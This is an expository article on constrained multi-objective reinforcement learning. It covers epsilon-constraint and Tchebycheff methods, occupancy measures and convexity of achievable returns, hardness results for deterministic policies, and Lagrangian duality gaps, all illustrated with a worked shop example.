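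Some of the other leads are small. On a task with a four-legged robot and two objectives, C-MORL scored 3.13 × 10⁵ and the runner-up 3.10 × 10⁵, but results varied by more than 0.2 × 10⁵ between runs. Liu and colleagues report a hypervolume gain of up to 35%, which matches C-MORL's lead over GPI-LS on a hopping-robot task with three objectives. Its lead over the strongest competitor on that task, MORL/D, was 18%.

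Liu and colleagues varied β on only one task, where it made almost no difference. The scores were 3.05, 3.07 and 3.08 × 10⁵ for β values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. On another task, choosing policies next to wide gaps instead of at random raised the score from 3.91 to 4.10 × 10⁷, but each method was run only three times.

These experiments are good evidence that constrained steps fill a front efficiently, but weaker evidence about unsupported points. C-MORL also had the highest expected utility on nine of the ten tasks, but that measure scores policies by weighted sums, so a policy like B would not raise it. The experiments did not test whether a policy can meet a floor set in advance.

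### Choosing thresholds from a model

Yang and colleagues also choose the thresholds adaptively, but for problems where each evaluation takes so many resources that only a hundred or so are feasible. Their method, STAGE-BO, is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose what to evaluate next.

In each round, STAGE-BO draws one plausible version of the objectives from the model and computes the Pareto front for that version. It then finds the point on this front that lies furthest from every result so far. That point's coordinates become the thresholds for all objectives but one, and STAGE-BO maximises the remaining one. The objectives take turns being maximised. The next experiment is the candidate with the best combination of expected improvement and probability of meeting the thresholds.

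Suppose the shop has tried only A and C, and the model predicts a roughly straight front between them. The widest gap is then in the middle, at a margin of about 20. Maximising revenue with a margin floor of 20 leads to B, even though the model predicted a revenue of 80 there.

On six benchmarks with two to six objectives, STAGE-BO generally covered the true front more closely than eight other methods and had a similar hypervolume. On two further engineering problems with constraints of their own, no method was best on both measures. Yang and colleagues warn that a poor model leads to poorly chosen targets, and that noisy measurements can distort the apparent gaps. Such noise matters for reinforcement learning, where people estimate a policy's expected return from a limited number of episodes.

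### Tchebycheff scalarization

Thresholds aren't the only way to reach B, since minimising the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point (100, 30), the best revenue and the best margin, also finds it. With a weight of 1 on revenue and 2.5 on margin, the weighted shortfalls are:

| Policy | Revenue | Margin | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 40 |

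B has the smallest value in the last column. These weights make B's two weighted shortfalls equal, so a policy could score below 25 only by beating B on both revenue and margin, and no policy does. The same method works for any Pareto-optimal point if each return's weight is one divided by the point's shortfall on that return. A has no shortfall in revenue, so Qiu and colleagues avoid dividing by zero by adding a tiny constant to every shortfall.

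For MDPs, Qiu and colleagues prove guarantees much like those of the epsilon-constraint method. The solutions across all positive weights are exactly the weakly Pareto-optimal policies, and a solution that is unique for its weights is Pareto-optimal. These guarantees hold for both deterministic and stochastic policies.

The methods differ in what the designer has to supply. With the weight on revenue fixed at 1, B wins for any margin weight between 1.25 and 4. The designer can't work out those limits from the floor of 18 alone, and they change with the business. If revenue doubles in December, the ideal point becomes (200, 30), and A and B tie at 50 when the margin weight is 2.5. A weight of 2, which previously selected B, now selects A, whose margin of 10 is below the floor. Tchebycheff weights are therefore useful for exploring a front or expressing a preference for balance, but a threshold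 states a requirement more directly.

### What the solver has to deliver

The epsilon-constraint method defines an optimization problem that another algorithm must solve. The theorems describe the best feasible policy, so they apply only if that algorithm finds it. Ogunleye and colleagues say the method can reach unsupported points, provided the solver finds the global optimum of each problem.

Wu and Lyu can nearly meet the condition. They write each problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which has linear formulas and some yes-or-no variables, and established solvers can prove that a solution to such a program is optimal. Training a neural network gives no such proof, because it improves the policy in small steps and may stop at a policy that no small step improves, even if a much better one exists.

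Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that with neural-network policies, finding even a weakly Pareto-optimal policy is NP-hard. They aim instead for Pareto-stationary policies, where no small change to the network's parameters improves all returns at once. Every Pareto-optimal policy has this property, but so do many worse ones. The convergence result for C-MORL likewise guarantees only a local optimum. Finding the best feasible deterministic policy can also be hard, even when the MDP is fully known.

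Tchebycheff scalarization has the same weakness. Its objective has sharp corners where one shortfall overtakes another as the largest, so it is awkward to optimise directly. Qiu and colleagues reformulate it and give an efficient algorithm for agents that randomise, but leave the deterministic case open.

The shop can check that a policy meets the margin floor more easily than it can check that no other policy meeting the floor earns more revenue. Suppose training at a floor of 18 produces a policy with a revenue of 70 and a margin of 19. The shop can confirm the margin by running the policy long enough and averaging the results. But B would earn 5 more in revenue and 1 more in margin, and the shop could not discover B by measuring the trained policy, however long it ran.

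## When the set of achievable returns is convex and when it is not

So far, the shop has had to pick one of its three policies and use it in every session. If it can randomise among them, its achievable set grows from three points to the whole triangle between them, and B is no longer on the Pareto front. Randomising also makes the achievable set convex in every MDP with finitely many states and actions, provided that all the rewards share a discount factor. The proof represents a policy by how it divides its time among states and actions. The same representation turns the CMDP into a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently.

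### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Here P is the probability under the policy when the first state comes from a fixed starting distribution μ. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. With γ = 0.9, the first step gets 10% of the weight, the second 9% and the third 8.1%.

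Expected returns follow directly from these shares:

(1 − γ) Vᵢ(π) = Σ x(s, a) rᵢ(s, a), summed over all pairs (s, a)

We can derive this by writing the expected reward at step t as the sum, over all pairs, of each pair's probability times its reward. We then multiply by γᵗ, add up the steps and group the terms by pair. If a policy spends 30% of its discounted time on a pair with a reward of 10, that pair contributes 3 to the right-hand side.

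Returns are therefore linear in x but not in the policy's action probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two successive decisions, where the return contains the product of the probabilities chosen at each. Working with x avoids such products.

Not every table of shares belongs to a policy, because an agent can't spend time in a state without getting there. The shares have to satisfy one flow equation for each state s:

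Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′), with the last sum over all pairs (s′, a′)

The left side is the time spent in s. On the right, the first term covers episodes that start in s, and the second covers transitions into s. To derive the equation, we separate step 0, which contributes (1 − γ) μ(s), from the later steps. At any later step, the probability of being in s is the sum, over all state-action pairs (s′, a′), of the probability of that pair one step earlier times the probability of moving from it to s. Each of these terms has one more factor of γ than the matching term in x(s′, a′), so γ multiplies the sum.

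Conversely, any non-negative x that satisfies the flow equations is the occupancy measure of some policy, which we can read off by dividing:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b)

In a state with a total share of zero, the policy can choose any action, since the agent never reaches that state. We can check that this policy has the occupancy measure x by substituting the policy into the flow equations. They become a linear system for the time spent in each state, which has exactly one solution when γ is below 1.

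The resulting policy is stationary, meaning its action probabilities depend only on the current state. So for any policy, even one that depends on the whole history, some stationary stochastic policy has the same occupancy measure and expected returns.

### The achievable set is a polytope

The flow equations are linear, so if two policies have occupancy measures x₁ and x₂, any weighted average of x₁ and x₂ also satisfies the equations and is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy. Returns are linear in x, so this policy's returns are the same weighted average of the original two policies' returns. Every point on the segment between two achievable points is therefore achievable, so the set of achievable returns is convex.

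The set of achievable returns is also a polytope. Finitely many linear equations and inequalities define the set of occupancy measures, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear map turns this set into the set of achievable returns. Grand-Clément describes the achievable set as the convex hull of the deterministic policies' return vectors, which is the smallest convex set containing them all.

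Averaging the returns of two policies usually doesn't mean averaging their action probabilities. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, derive the correct probabilities for agents judged on their long-run average cost per step. Consider two deterministic policies that differ in a single state, where one spends a share d₁ of its time and the other a share d₂. To give the first policy's returns a weight of b, the agent has to take the first policy's action in that state with probability

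α = b d₁ / (b d₁ + (1 − b) d₂)

With d₁ = 10%, d₂ = 30% and b = 0.5, α is 0.25. The first policy's action keeps the agent away from the state for ten steps on average, and the second policy's action for about three, so the agent has to take the second action three times as often to divide its time equally.

### The CMDP as a linear program

With the occupancy measure as the unknown, the whole CMDP becomes linear:

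maximise Σ x(s, a) r₀(s, a) over x ≥ 0

subject to Σ x(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) ≥ (1 − γ) θᵢ for i = 1, …, n, and the flow equation for each state

The linear program has one variable for each state-action pair. Solvers handle such programs in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But the program requires all the transition probabilities, and a real shop has far too many states to list. The linear program is therefore more useful as theory than as a way to train a ranking agent.

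The two-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* can be solved by hand. Moving from left to right pays +1 under r₀ and −1 under r₁, and staying on the right pays 1 under both. Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75, γ = 0, and the return from r₁ must be at least zero. Only the first step counts, so the flow equations fix the share of time on the left at 0.75 and on the right at 0.25. If the agent spends a share m of its time moving right, the return from r₀ is 0.25 + m and the return from r₁ is 0.25 − m. The floor on r₁ therefore limits m to at most 0.25, so the highest achievable return from r₀ is 0.5.

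The policy is to move with probability 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The only deterministic policy that meets the floor never moves, and it earns half as much.

The best policy here also depends on where episodes begin. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.6 instead, it should move with probability 2/3. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is optimal for every starting distribution at once.

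With n floors, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. By a standard result on linear programs, a solution at a corner has at most as many non-zero variables as there are equations and floors, which is S + n for S states. Each state the agent visits needs at least one non-zero variable, which leaves at most n for additional actions. (States the agent never visits drop out of the count along with their equations.) So with a single margin floor, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, however many states there are. If the floor rules out nothing the agent would have chosen without it, no state needs randomisation.

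Luo and Pappas derive a related count from the geometry of the achievable set. With K objectives, every face on the boundary of the set has at most K − 1 dimensions, so a mixture of at most K deterministic policies can reach any point on the Pareto front. For revenue and margin, two policies are enough. These counts describe the simplest optimal policy, and a learning algorithm may well find one that randomises in many more states.

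### The shop with randomised policies

If the shop plays C with probability q and A otherwise, drawing again for each session, the expected margin is 10 + 20q and the expected revenue is 100 − 40q. A floor of 18 on expected margin requires q to be at least 0.4, and since revenue falls as q rises, 0.4 is the best choice. The expected margin is then 18 and the expected revenue is 84, although 60% of sessions bring in a margin of only 10.

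B earns 75, so insisting on a single policy costs the shop 9 per session. Using B in the mixture doesn't help either. To reach 18 with A and B, the shop would have to play B 80% of the time, for a revenue of 80. At other floors the cost varies:

| Margin floor | Best single policy | Its revenue | Best mixture | Its revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 100 | A alone | 100 |
| 14 | B | 75 | 80% A, 20% C | 92 |
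| 18 | B | 75 | 60% A, 40% C | 84 |
| 20 | B | 75 | 50% A, 50% C | 80 |
| 24 | C | 60 | 30% A, 70% C | 72 |
| 30 | C | 60 | C alone | 60 |

As the floor rises, revenue drops in two steps with single policies but falls steadily with mixtures, by 2 for each extra unit of margin.

The even mixture has a revenue of 80 and a margin of 20, so it dominates B, which has the same margin and 5 less revenue. B is Pareto-optimal, and therefore an unsupported point, only if the shop bars randomisation. The epsilon-constraint method would return the 60/40 mixture instead of B if the shop allowed mixtures.

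### Why weighted sums can still fail

Because the achievable set is convex, every Pareto-optimal return vector maximizes some weighted sum of the returns. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) report in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that for more than a decade the field considered the achievable sets of stationary policies to be irregular in shape. They identify this view as the main reason many researchers believed that weighted sums can't find every Pareto-optimal policy.

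Lu and colleagues prove that these sets are convex for stationary stochastic policies in finite MDPs with a common discount factor. Their main proof uses the fact that changing a policy's action probabilities in one state moves its returns along a straight line. If a policy isn't optimal for any weights, including negative ones, a suitable combination of small changes of this kind can move its returns in any direction. They also give a shorter proof based on the convexity of the set of occupancy measures, which Kallenberg had established 40 years earlier, in 1983, in research on constrained MDPs.

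But convexity only guarantees that the right weights exist. Lu and colleagues give two reasons why algorithms based on weighted sums still find few of the available trade-offs, and their own example, with two states and two actions, illustrates both. In state 1, action a pays (1, 5) and action b pays (5, 1). In state 2, a pays (10, 1) and b pays (5, 2). Whatever the agent does, it is equally likely to be in either state at the next step, and γ is 0.5. For a deterministic policy that starts in state 1, the returns work out at 1.5 times the reward in state 1 plus 0.5 times the reward in state 2:

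| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | First return | Second return |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | 4 | 8.5 |
| a | a | 6.5 | 8 |
| b | b | 10 | 2.5 |
| b | a | 12.5 | 2 |

None of the four dominates another, but, as with B, a mixture of two other policies dominates the policy with returns (10, 2.5). Mixing 40% of (6.5, 8) with 60% of (12.5, 2) gives (10.1, 4.4). The Pareto front is the two segments joining the other three points, so every point on it except those three requires a stochastic policy.

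Most learning algorithms, however, tend to look for deterministic policies. This loses nothing in an MDP with a single reward, because such an MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy. But when the reward is a weighted sum, restricting the search to deterministic policies excludes nearly the whole front.

The other reason is that almost all weights select corners. Give the second return a weight of 1 and the first a weight of w. The highest-scoring point is (4, 8.5) for w below 0.2, (6.5, 8) for w between 0.2 and 1, and (12.5, 2) for w above 1. Stochastic policies are optimal only when w is exactly 0.2 or 1, where they tie with the corners, just as the shop's mixtures of A and C do at w = 2.

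Lu and colleagues deal with both problems by adding an entropy bonus to every reward. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions, so the bonus favours randomising. It also rounds off the flat faces of the front, so each set of positive weights has a single best return vector, which shifts gradually as the weights change.

For the shop, we can calculate the effect by treating the three policies as three actions. If we add a bonus of 5 times the entropy to the merged score and set the weight to w = 1.88, we play A 52% of the time, B 15% and C 32%, which gives a margin of 18.0 and revenue of 83.2. This keeps most of the advantage over B, but the bonus wastes some sessions on B, and we still have to find the right weight.

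In tests on four simulated robots, the resulting algorithm, CAPQL, achieved higher weighted returns than its competitors, averaged over randomly chosen weights. On the hopping robot, a larger bonus made training faster and steadier, but the largest one lowered the final result, so the bonus needed tuning. Some competing methods could choose from only a coarse grid of actions, which may have lowered their returns, though CAPQL also beat a version without that restriction. These scores are weak evidence that CAPQL reaches the faces of the front, because a corner policy always achieves the best weighted return. The two-state example is better evidence, because the learned returns covered the whole front once the bonus was large enough, while an algorithm without the bonus fluctuated between the corners.

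### What a random draw can repair

The convexity proof assumes that the agent may use any stochastic policy, that each criterion is an expected return, and that all the returns share a discount factor. If any of these conditions fails, the achievable set may not be convex. A mixed policy, which picks a policy at random at the start of each episode, often restores convexity. If it picks π₁ with probability q and π₂ otherwise, every expected return is q times that of π₁ plus (1 − q) times that of π₂. This holds for any class of policies and doesn't use the Markov property, but it requires each criterion to be an average over episodes.

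**Deterministic policies.** An organisation may have good reasons to forbid randomisation. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that if a website chooses at random what each visitor sees, people will ask about accountability, reproducibility and explanations. A stored sequence of pseudorandom numbers makes the decisions reproducible but doesn't explain why one customer got a worse result than another. Grand-Clément raises the same difficulty for doctors, who would have to justify a randomly chosen treatment. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

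A random draw at the start of each episode restores convexity here, but whether it is acceptable depends on the objection to randomising. It would satisfy someone who only minds a car behaving erratically during a journey, since the car would follow one deterministic policy from start to finish, but not someone who wants all customers treated alike. If the shop's only concern is reproducibility, it can avoid random numbers by using A in three of every five sessions and C in the other two, on a fixed schedule. Over each block of five sessions, the average margin is 18 and the average revenue is 84.

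In some MDPs with infinitely many states, deterministic policies can achieve every vector of expected returns that randomised policies can. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, prove this for problems with bounded rewards and a fixed starting distribution in which no single state ever has a positive probability, at the start or after any action. Roughly speaking, the state supplies the randomness. If the shop recorded each shopper's arrival time with unlimited precision, it could use A whenever the fraction of the current second was below 0.6 and C otherwise. That rule is deterministic, but a customer who objects to unequal treatment would probably object to it as much as to randomisation.

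**Restricted policy classes.** A class of stochastic policies may still be too restricted for the proof to apply. Suppose each session has two pages and there is no discounting. The reward r₀ is 1 if both pages promote bestsellers, and r₁ is 1 if both promote the store's own brands. A neural network that receives neither the page number nor the previous page as input must promote bestsellers with the same probability p on both pages. Its expected returns are p² and (1 − p)², so p = 0.5 yields only 0.25 on each. The front curves inwards between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a weighted sum finds only the two endpoints.

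If the shop tosses a coin once per session and uses the result for both pages, it gets 0.5 on each return. Drawing one policy at random per session makes the set of achievable returns convex for any restricted class, but the shop has to store all the networks it draws from.

Even with the full state as input, a network of fixed size may be unable to represent the policy that corresponds to an averaged occupancy measure, so the theorem for finite MDPs doesn't automatically apply to it.

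**Different discount factors.** Li and Czarnecki (2019), in *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning*, credit Chatterjee and colleagues (2006) with proving that stationary stochastic policies are enough for Pareto-optimality when all objectives share a discount factor. Objectives with different discount factors weight the steps differently, so each has its own occupancy measure, and averaging one measure doesn't average the others.

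A variant of the two-state example shows what can go wrong when the discount factors differ. The agent starts on the left, and the only rewards are +1 from r₀ and −1 from r₁ for moving to the right. The discount factor is 0 for r₀ and 0.5 for r₁. An agent that moves with probability 0.5 at every step has a return of 0.5 from r₀, since only an immediate move counts, and −(1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …) = −2/3 from r₁. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin once and either moves immediately or never moves, its return from r₀ is still 0.5, but its return from r₁ is only −0.5. No stationary policy does as well on both.

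A random draw at the start therefore restores convexity. A single policy with memory can do the same by storing its earlier choice to stay. Grand-Clément proves a similar result for objectives that differ in their transition probabilities, such as a shop's returns under two competing models of its customers. The set of returns achievable by all policies is always convex in that setting, but the set for stationary policies may not be. In the proof, a policy with memory reproduces the effect of the random draw by adjusting its action probabilities according to how likely each of the two original policies was to produce the history so far.

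Drawing a policy at random can make some criteria worse, such as variance. Each of the shop's three policies gives its own fixed margin in every session, so each has zero variance. The even mixture of A and C gives margins of 10 and 30 equally often, so its variance is 100. In general, a mixture's variance is the average of the policies' variances plus the variance of their means, so drawing between policies with different means adds variance.

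If the shop counts low variance as a third objective, the even mixture no longer dominates B. The mixture earns 5 more in revenue at the same expected margin, but B's margin never varies. The point halfway between A and C, with a revenue of 80, a margin of 20 and no variance, can't be achieved even with a random draw.

Some other measures of risk do average under random draws. Li and Czarnecki describe two investments with the same expected profit of 8. The first gains 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 10, and the second gains 20 with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses 20. An investor who can't afford to lose more than 15 should choose the first. The probability of losing more than 15 is 0 for the first and 0.3 for the second, and choosing between them with a fair coin gives 0.15. A probability is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise,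 so random draws average it like any other expected return. The set of achievable returns therefore stays convex if the shop limits how often the margin falls below some level, but not if it limits the variance.

### How hard it is to do without randomness

Barring randomisation also makes the problem much harder to solve. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* works through a proof, based on Feinberg's 2000 result, that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets all the constraints is NP-hard. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem could also be used to solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

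The proof starts from one of these, the Hamiltonian cycle problem. Given a network of points joined by arrows, it asks whether some route follows the arrows, visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. To turn this into an MDP, let each point be a state and each outgoing arrow an action. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it leaves the starting point and nothing otherwise. A deterministic policy always takes the same arrow out of a given point, so the agent either never returns to the start or goes round the same loop for ever. If the loop has m points, the return is

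1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ)

For a network of N points, the constraints set a floor and a ceiling at the same value, so the return must be exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ). If N = 4 and γ = 0.5, the target is 16/15. A loop of three points gives 8/7, a loop of two gives 4/3, and never coming back gives 1. Only a loop through all four points hits the target, so some deterministic policy meets the constraints if and only if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

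Randomisation makes this question easy, because an agent can hit the target without a Hamiltonian cycle. If one policy never returns to the start and another loops between two points, playing the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2 gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 4/3 = 16/15. The linear program finds such a solution quickly, but the solution doesn't show whether a Hamiltonian cycle exists.

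Different discount factors also make it hard to check whether agents that randomise can meet the constraints. The post cites another result from Feinberg's paper, that checking whether any stationary policy meets all the constraints is NP-hard with m states and 2m − 1 constraints that all have different discount factors.

With a single constraint, finding a feasible deterministic policy is easy, since the agent only has to minimise the cost. Finding the best one is still NP-hard, because the knapsack problem is a special case. In that problem, the agent considers items of different values and weights one at a time, and takes or leaves each to pack as much value as possible within a weight limit. A stochastic policy can take the last item with probability 0.3, say, so that the expected weight exactly meets the limit. A problem with one constraint needs randomisation in at most one state, which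 here is the state where the agent considers that item.

Approximate solutions are easier to find. McMahan gives an algorithm for finding deterministic policies in problems with one constraint and a fixed number of steps. The policy it finds stays within the budget, and its value is within ε of the best possible for a deterministic policy. The algorithm minimises cost subject to a required value, rather than maximising value subject to a budget. At each step, the agent divides the value it still has to earn among the possible next states. The algorithm rounds these required values to keep their number manageable. The rounding can lower the policy's value slightly but can't push its cost over the budget.

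The method also covers limits on the total cost of every possible episode and on the running total at every step. It settled a question that had been open for nearly 25 years, but its polynomial running time is mainly a theoretical result, because the bound grows with the seventh power of the number of steps and the fifth power of the number of states. For 10 steps, 100 states, 10 actions, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 10²¹ operations, ignoring constant factors.

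McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that with two or more limits on running totals, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore finds a policy that can exceed each limit by up to ε but is worth at least as much as the best policy that meets every limit. The agent divides its remaining budgets among the possible next states, and the algorithm rounds the budgets.

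This gave the first polynomial-time guarantees for deterministic policies with several expectation constraints, for limits on the probability of exceeding a budget, and for combinations of constraint types. For constraints on anything other than expected values, finding exact solutions is NP-hard even if the agent may randomise.

The guarantee requires costs of moderate size and a fixed number of constraints, because each further constraint raises the exponents in the bound. With one constraint, the bound grows with the seventh power of the number of steps and the sixth power of the number of states. With three constraints, those exponents are 19 and 14. If the number of constraints may grow with the problem size, even finding a policy within ε of the limits can be NP-hard.

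If the floor comes from a loan agreement, falling short by ε may be unacceptable. With ε = 0.1, the shop could enforce a floor of 20 by requiring 20.1. But B, whose margin is exactly 20, would then be infeasible, and the algorithm would guarantee only C's revenue of 60 instead of B's 75.

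## Lagrangian relaxation and the duality gap

Like the epsilon-constraint method, Lagrangian relaxation takes the floor as an input, but it uses a weight to enforce it. With one constraint, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V₀(π) + λ (V₁(π) − θ)

where the multiplier λ is at least 0. What we get from it depends on whether we choose the policy or the multiplier first.

Suppose we choose the policy first, and then the λ ≥ 0 that makes L as small as possible. If the policy meets the floor, the slack V₁(π) − θ is at least 0, so the smallest value of L is V₀(π), at λ = 0. If the policy misses the floor, L falls without limit as λ grows. The policy that maximizes this smallest value is therefore the best feasible policy, so choosing in this order solves the original CMDP.

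Lagrangian relaxation reverses the order of optimisation. We fix λ, find the policy that maximises L, and then look for the best λ. Each inner problem is an ordinary MDP with a single reward, which standard algorithms can solve, but reversing the order can change the answer.

### The dual function

The dual function gives the maximum of L for each λ:

d(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ)

The dual function d(λ) is an upper bound on the return V₀ of any feasible policy. If π is feasible, then λ times its slack is at least 0, so V₀(π) ≤ L(π, λ) ≤ d(λ). This result, called weak duality, holds for any policy class and any shape of achievable set. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best feasible return.

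Multiplying out the Lagrangian gives V₀(π) + λV₁(π) − λθ. The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is optimal. For a fixed λ, the inner problem is therefore a weighted sum with w = λ. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) make the same identification in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* and describe the dual problem as a search for the weighted-sum problem whose value is closest to the constrained optimum.

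The floor affects only the choice of λ. For any λ, the inner maximisation returns a supported point, so plain Lagrangian relaxation misses unsupported points just as a fixed weight does.

### The gap in the shop

With a floor of 18, the Lagrangian is 100 − 8λ for A, 75 + 2λ for B and 60 + 12λ for C:

| λ | A | B | C | d(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 60 | 100 |
| 1 | 92 | 77 | 72 | 92 |
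| 2 | 84 | 79 | 84 | 84 |
| 2.5 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 76 | 81 | 96 | 96 |

Each policy's Lagrangian is a straight line in λ whose slope is the policy's slack, and d(λ) is the height of the highest line at λ. d(λ) falls along A's line until λ = 2 and then rises along C's, so the lowest upper bound is 84, at λ = 2. The best feasible deterministic policy, B, achieves 75, which leaves a duality gap of 9.

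This gap has two parts. At λ = 2, B scores 79, which is 5 less than A and C, because B lies 5 below the line from A to C on the plot of revenue against margin. The other 4 is B's surplus margin of 2 multiplied by λ. With a floor of 20, B has no surplus and the gap is 5.

At every floor the shop can meet, the bound equals the revenue of the best mixture of A and C, even if the shop isn't allowed to use mixtures. At a floor of 14 the bound is 92 and the gap is 17, and at a floor of 24 the bound is 72 and the gap is 12. The gap is zero at floors of 10 and 30, which A and C meet exactly.

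A gap can also appear when every policy is supported. If B earned 85, it would lie above the line from A to C. The lowest bound would then be 88, at λ = 1.5, but the best feasible single policy would earn only 85, leaving a gap of 3 because a floor of 18 falls between the margins of A and B.

### The multiplier as a price

If the shop may randomise, the 60/40 mixture of A and C raises the best feasible revenue from 75 to 84. The bound stays at 84, because a mixture's Lagrangian is an average of its policies' Lagrangians and can't exceed the highest of them. So no mixture that meets the floor can earn more than 84, and the gap closes.

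The multiplier of 2 is the revenue lost for each unit increase in the margin floor. For example, raising the floor from 18 to 19 increases C's share from 40% to 45% and lowers revenue from 84 to 82. Prytula recommends this reading for business decisions because managers can see how much revenue they would gain by lowering the floor slightly. The floor and the available policies determine the multiplier, so a designer does not have to guess it as they would a weight.

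For larger changes, the multiplier gives only an upper bound on how much more the shop can earn. With a multiplier of 2, lowering the floor from 18 to 5 can add at most 26 of revenue. The actual gain is 16, because revenue rises from 84 to 100, the most any policy can earn. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) also uses the multiplier to bound how much the best return can rise when the designer relaxes a constraint.

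A shop that has to use a single policy shouldn't rely on λ at all. Its dual problem also gives λ = 2, but raising the floor slightly from 18 doesn't change its best achievable return, while raising it slightly from 20 lowers that return by 15.

### Why the gap closes in general

Paternain and colleagues prove that a CMDP has no duality gap under three conditions: the rewards are bounded, the agent may use any stochastic policy, and some policy strictly exceeds every floor (Slater's condition, or strict feasibility). The theorem isn't obvious, because expected returns are not concave in a policy's action probabilities, and non-convex problems often have a gap.

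This result was already known for finite MDPs, where the CMDP is a linear program in the occupancy measure, because a linear program with an optimal solution has no duality gap. Paternain and colleagues' theorem also covers continuous states and actions, such as the position of a robot and the force of its motors.

Let P(θ) be the highest V₀ that any policy can achieve with a floor of θ. The first step of the proof is to show that P is concave, meaning that its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. Take two floors, θ₁ and θ₂, and a best policy for each. Averaging the two policies' occupancy measures gives a policy whose returns are the same average of the two policies' returns. That policy meets the averaged floor, so P at the averaged floor is at least the average of P(θ₁) and P(θ₂).

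The second step is to draw a straight line that touches the graph of P at θ and lies on or above it everywhere else. A concave function has such a line at every point inside its range. Call its slope −λ\*. Raising the floor can't raise P, so λ\* is at least 0. Now take any policy π. Its return V₀(π) is at most P(V₁(π)), because π itself meets a floor of V₁(π). The line lies above P, so

V₀(π) ≤ P(θ) − λ\* (V₁(π) − θ)

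Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ\*) ≤ P(θ) for every policy π, so d(λ\*) ≤ P(θ). Weak duality gives d(λ\*) ≥ P(θ), so the duality gap is zero. The multiplier is minus the slope of P, so it is the rate at which the optimal value falls as θ increases.

In the shop example, if policies can be mixed, P is 100 for floors up to 10 and then falls linearly, as 120 − 2θ, to 60 at a floor of 30. If only single policies are allowed, P is a step function with values 100, 75 and 60. The proof then fails because any line through the point at a floor of 18 and a revenue of 75 passes below some other part of the graph of P.

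### Strict feasibility

Slater's condition rules out a floor at the very end of the feasible range, where the touching line may be vertical. Suppose that revenue is √(1 − m²) at a margin of m between 0 and 1, so the front is a quarter circle, and that the floor on the margin is 1. Only m = 1 is feasible, with a revenue of 0. The dual function is √(1 + λ²) − λ, which is about 0.05 at λ = 10 and 0.005 at λ = 100. This bound approaches 0 as λ grows but does not reach it at any finite λ.

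For a single constraint, we can check the condition by solving an ordinary MDP that maximises only the constrained return (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*). The shop's highest margin is C's 30, so any floor below 30 satisfies the condition.

Strict feasibility also limits how large the multiplier can be. Suppose some policy exceeds the floor by ξ and earns V₀. With no gap, the optimal revenue P\* equals d(λ\*), which is at least V₀ + λ\*ξ. Therefore

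λ\* ≤ (P\* − V₀) / ξ

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) includes a short proof of this kind. For the shop, C has a surplus of 12 and earns 60, so the multiplier can't exceed (84 − 60)/12 = 2, which is its exact value. B gives a looser limit of 4.5. Such limits are useful in practice because they reduce the range an algorithm has to search.

### The loss from using a neural network

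A neural network with a fixed number of parameters can't represent every stochastic policy. Paternain and colleagues therefore assume that it can come close to any of them: in every state, the differences between the network's action probabilities and the target policy's add up to at most ε. They then bound the dual optimum D for the network:

P\* ≥ D ≥ P\* − (B₀ + ΛB) ε / (1 − γ)

B₀ is the largest size of the main reward, and B is the largest size of any constrained reward. Λ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly stricter problem, with every floor raised by Bε/(1 − γ).

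The bound relies on a safety margin. A network that imitates the best policy for stricter floors may lose some of each return, but it still meets the original floors. Its total loss relative to P\* is the main return given up to meet the stricter floors plus the main return lost through imperfect imitation. The best feasible network is therefore also within this distance of P\*, which limits the network's own duality gap.

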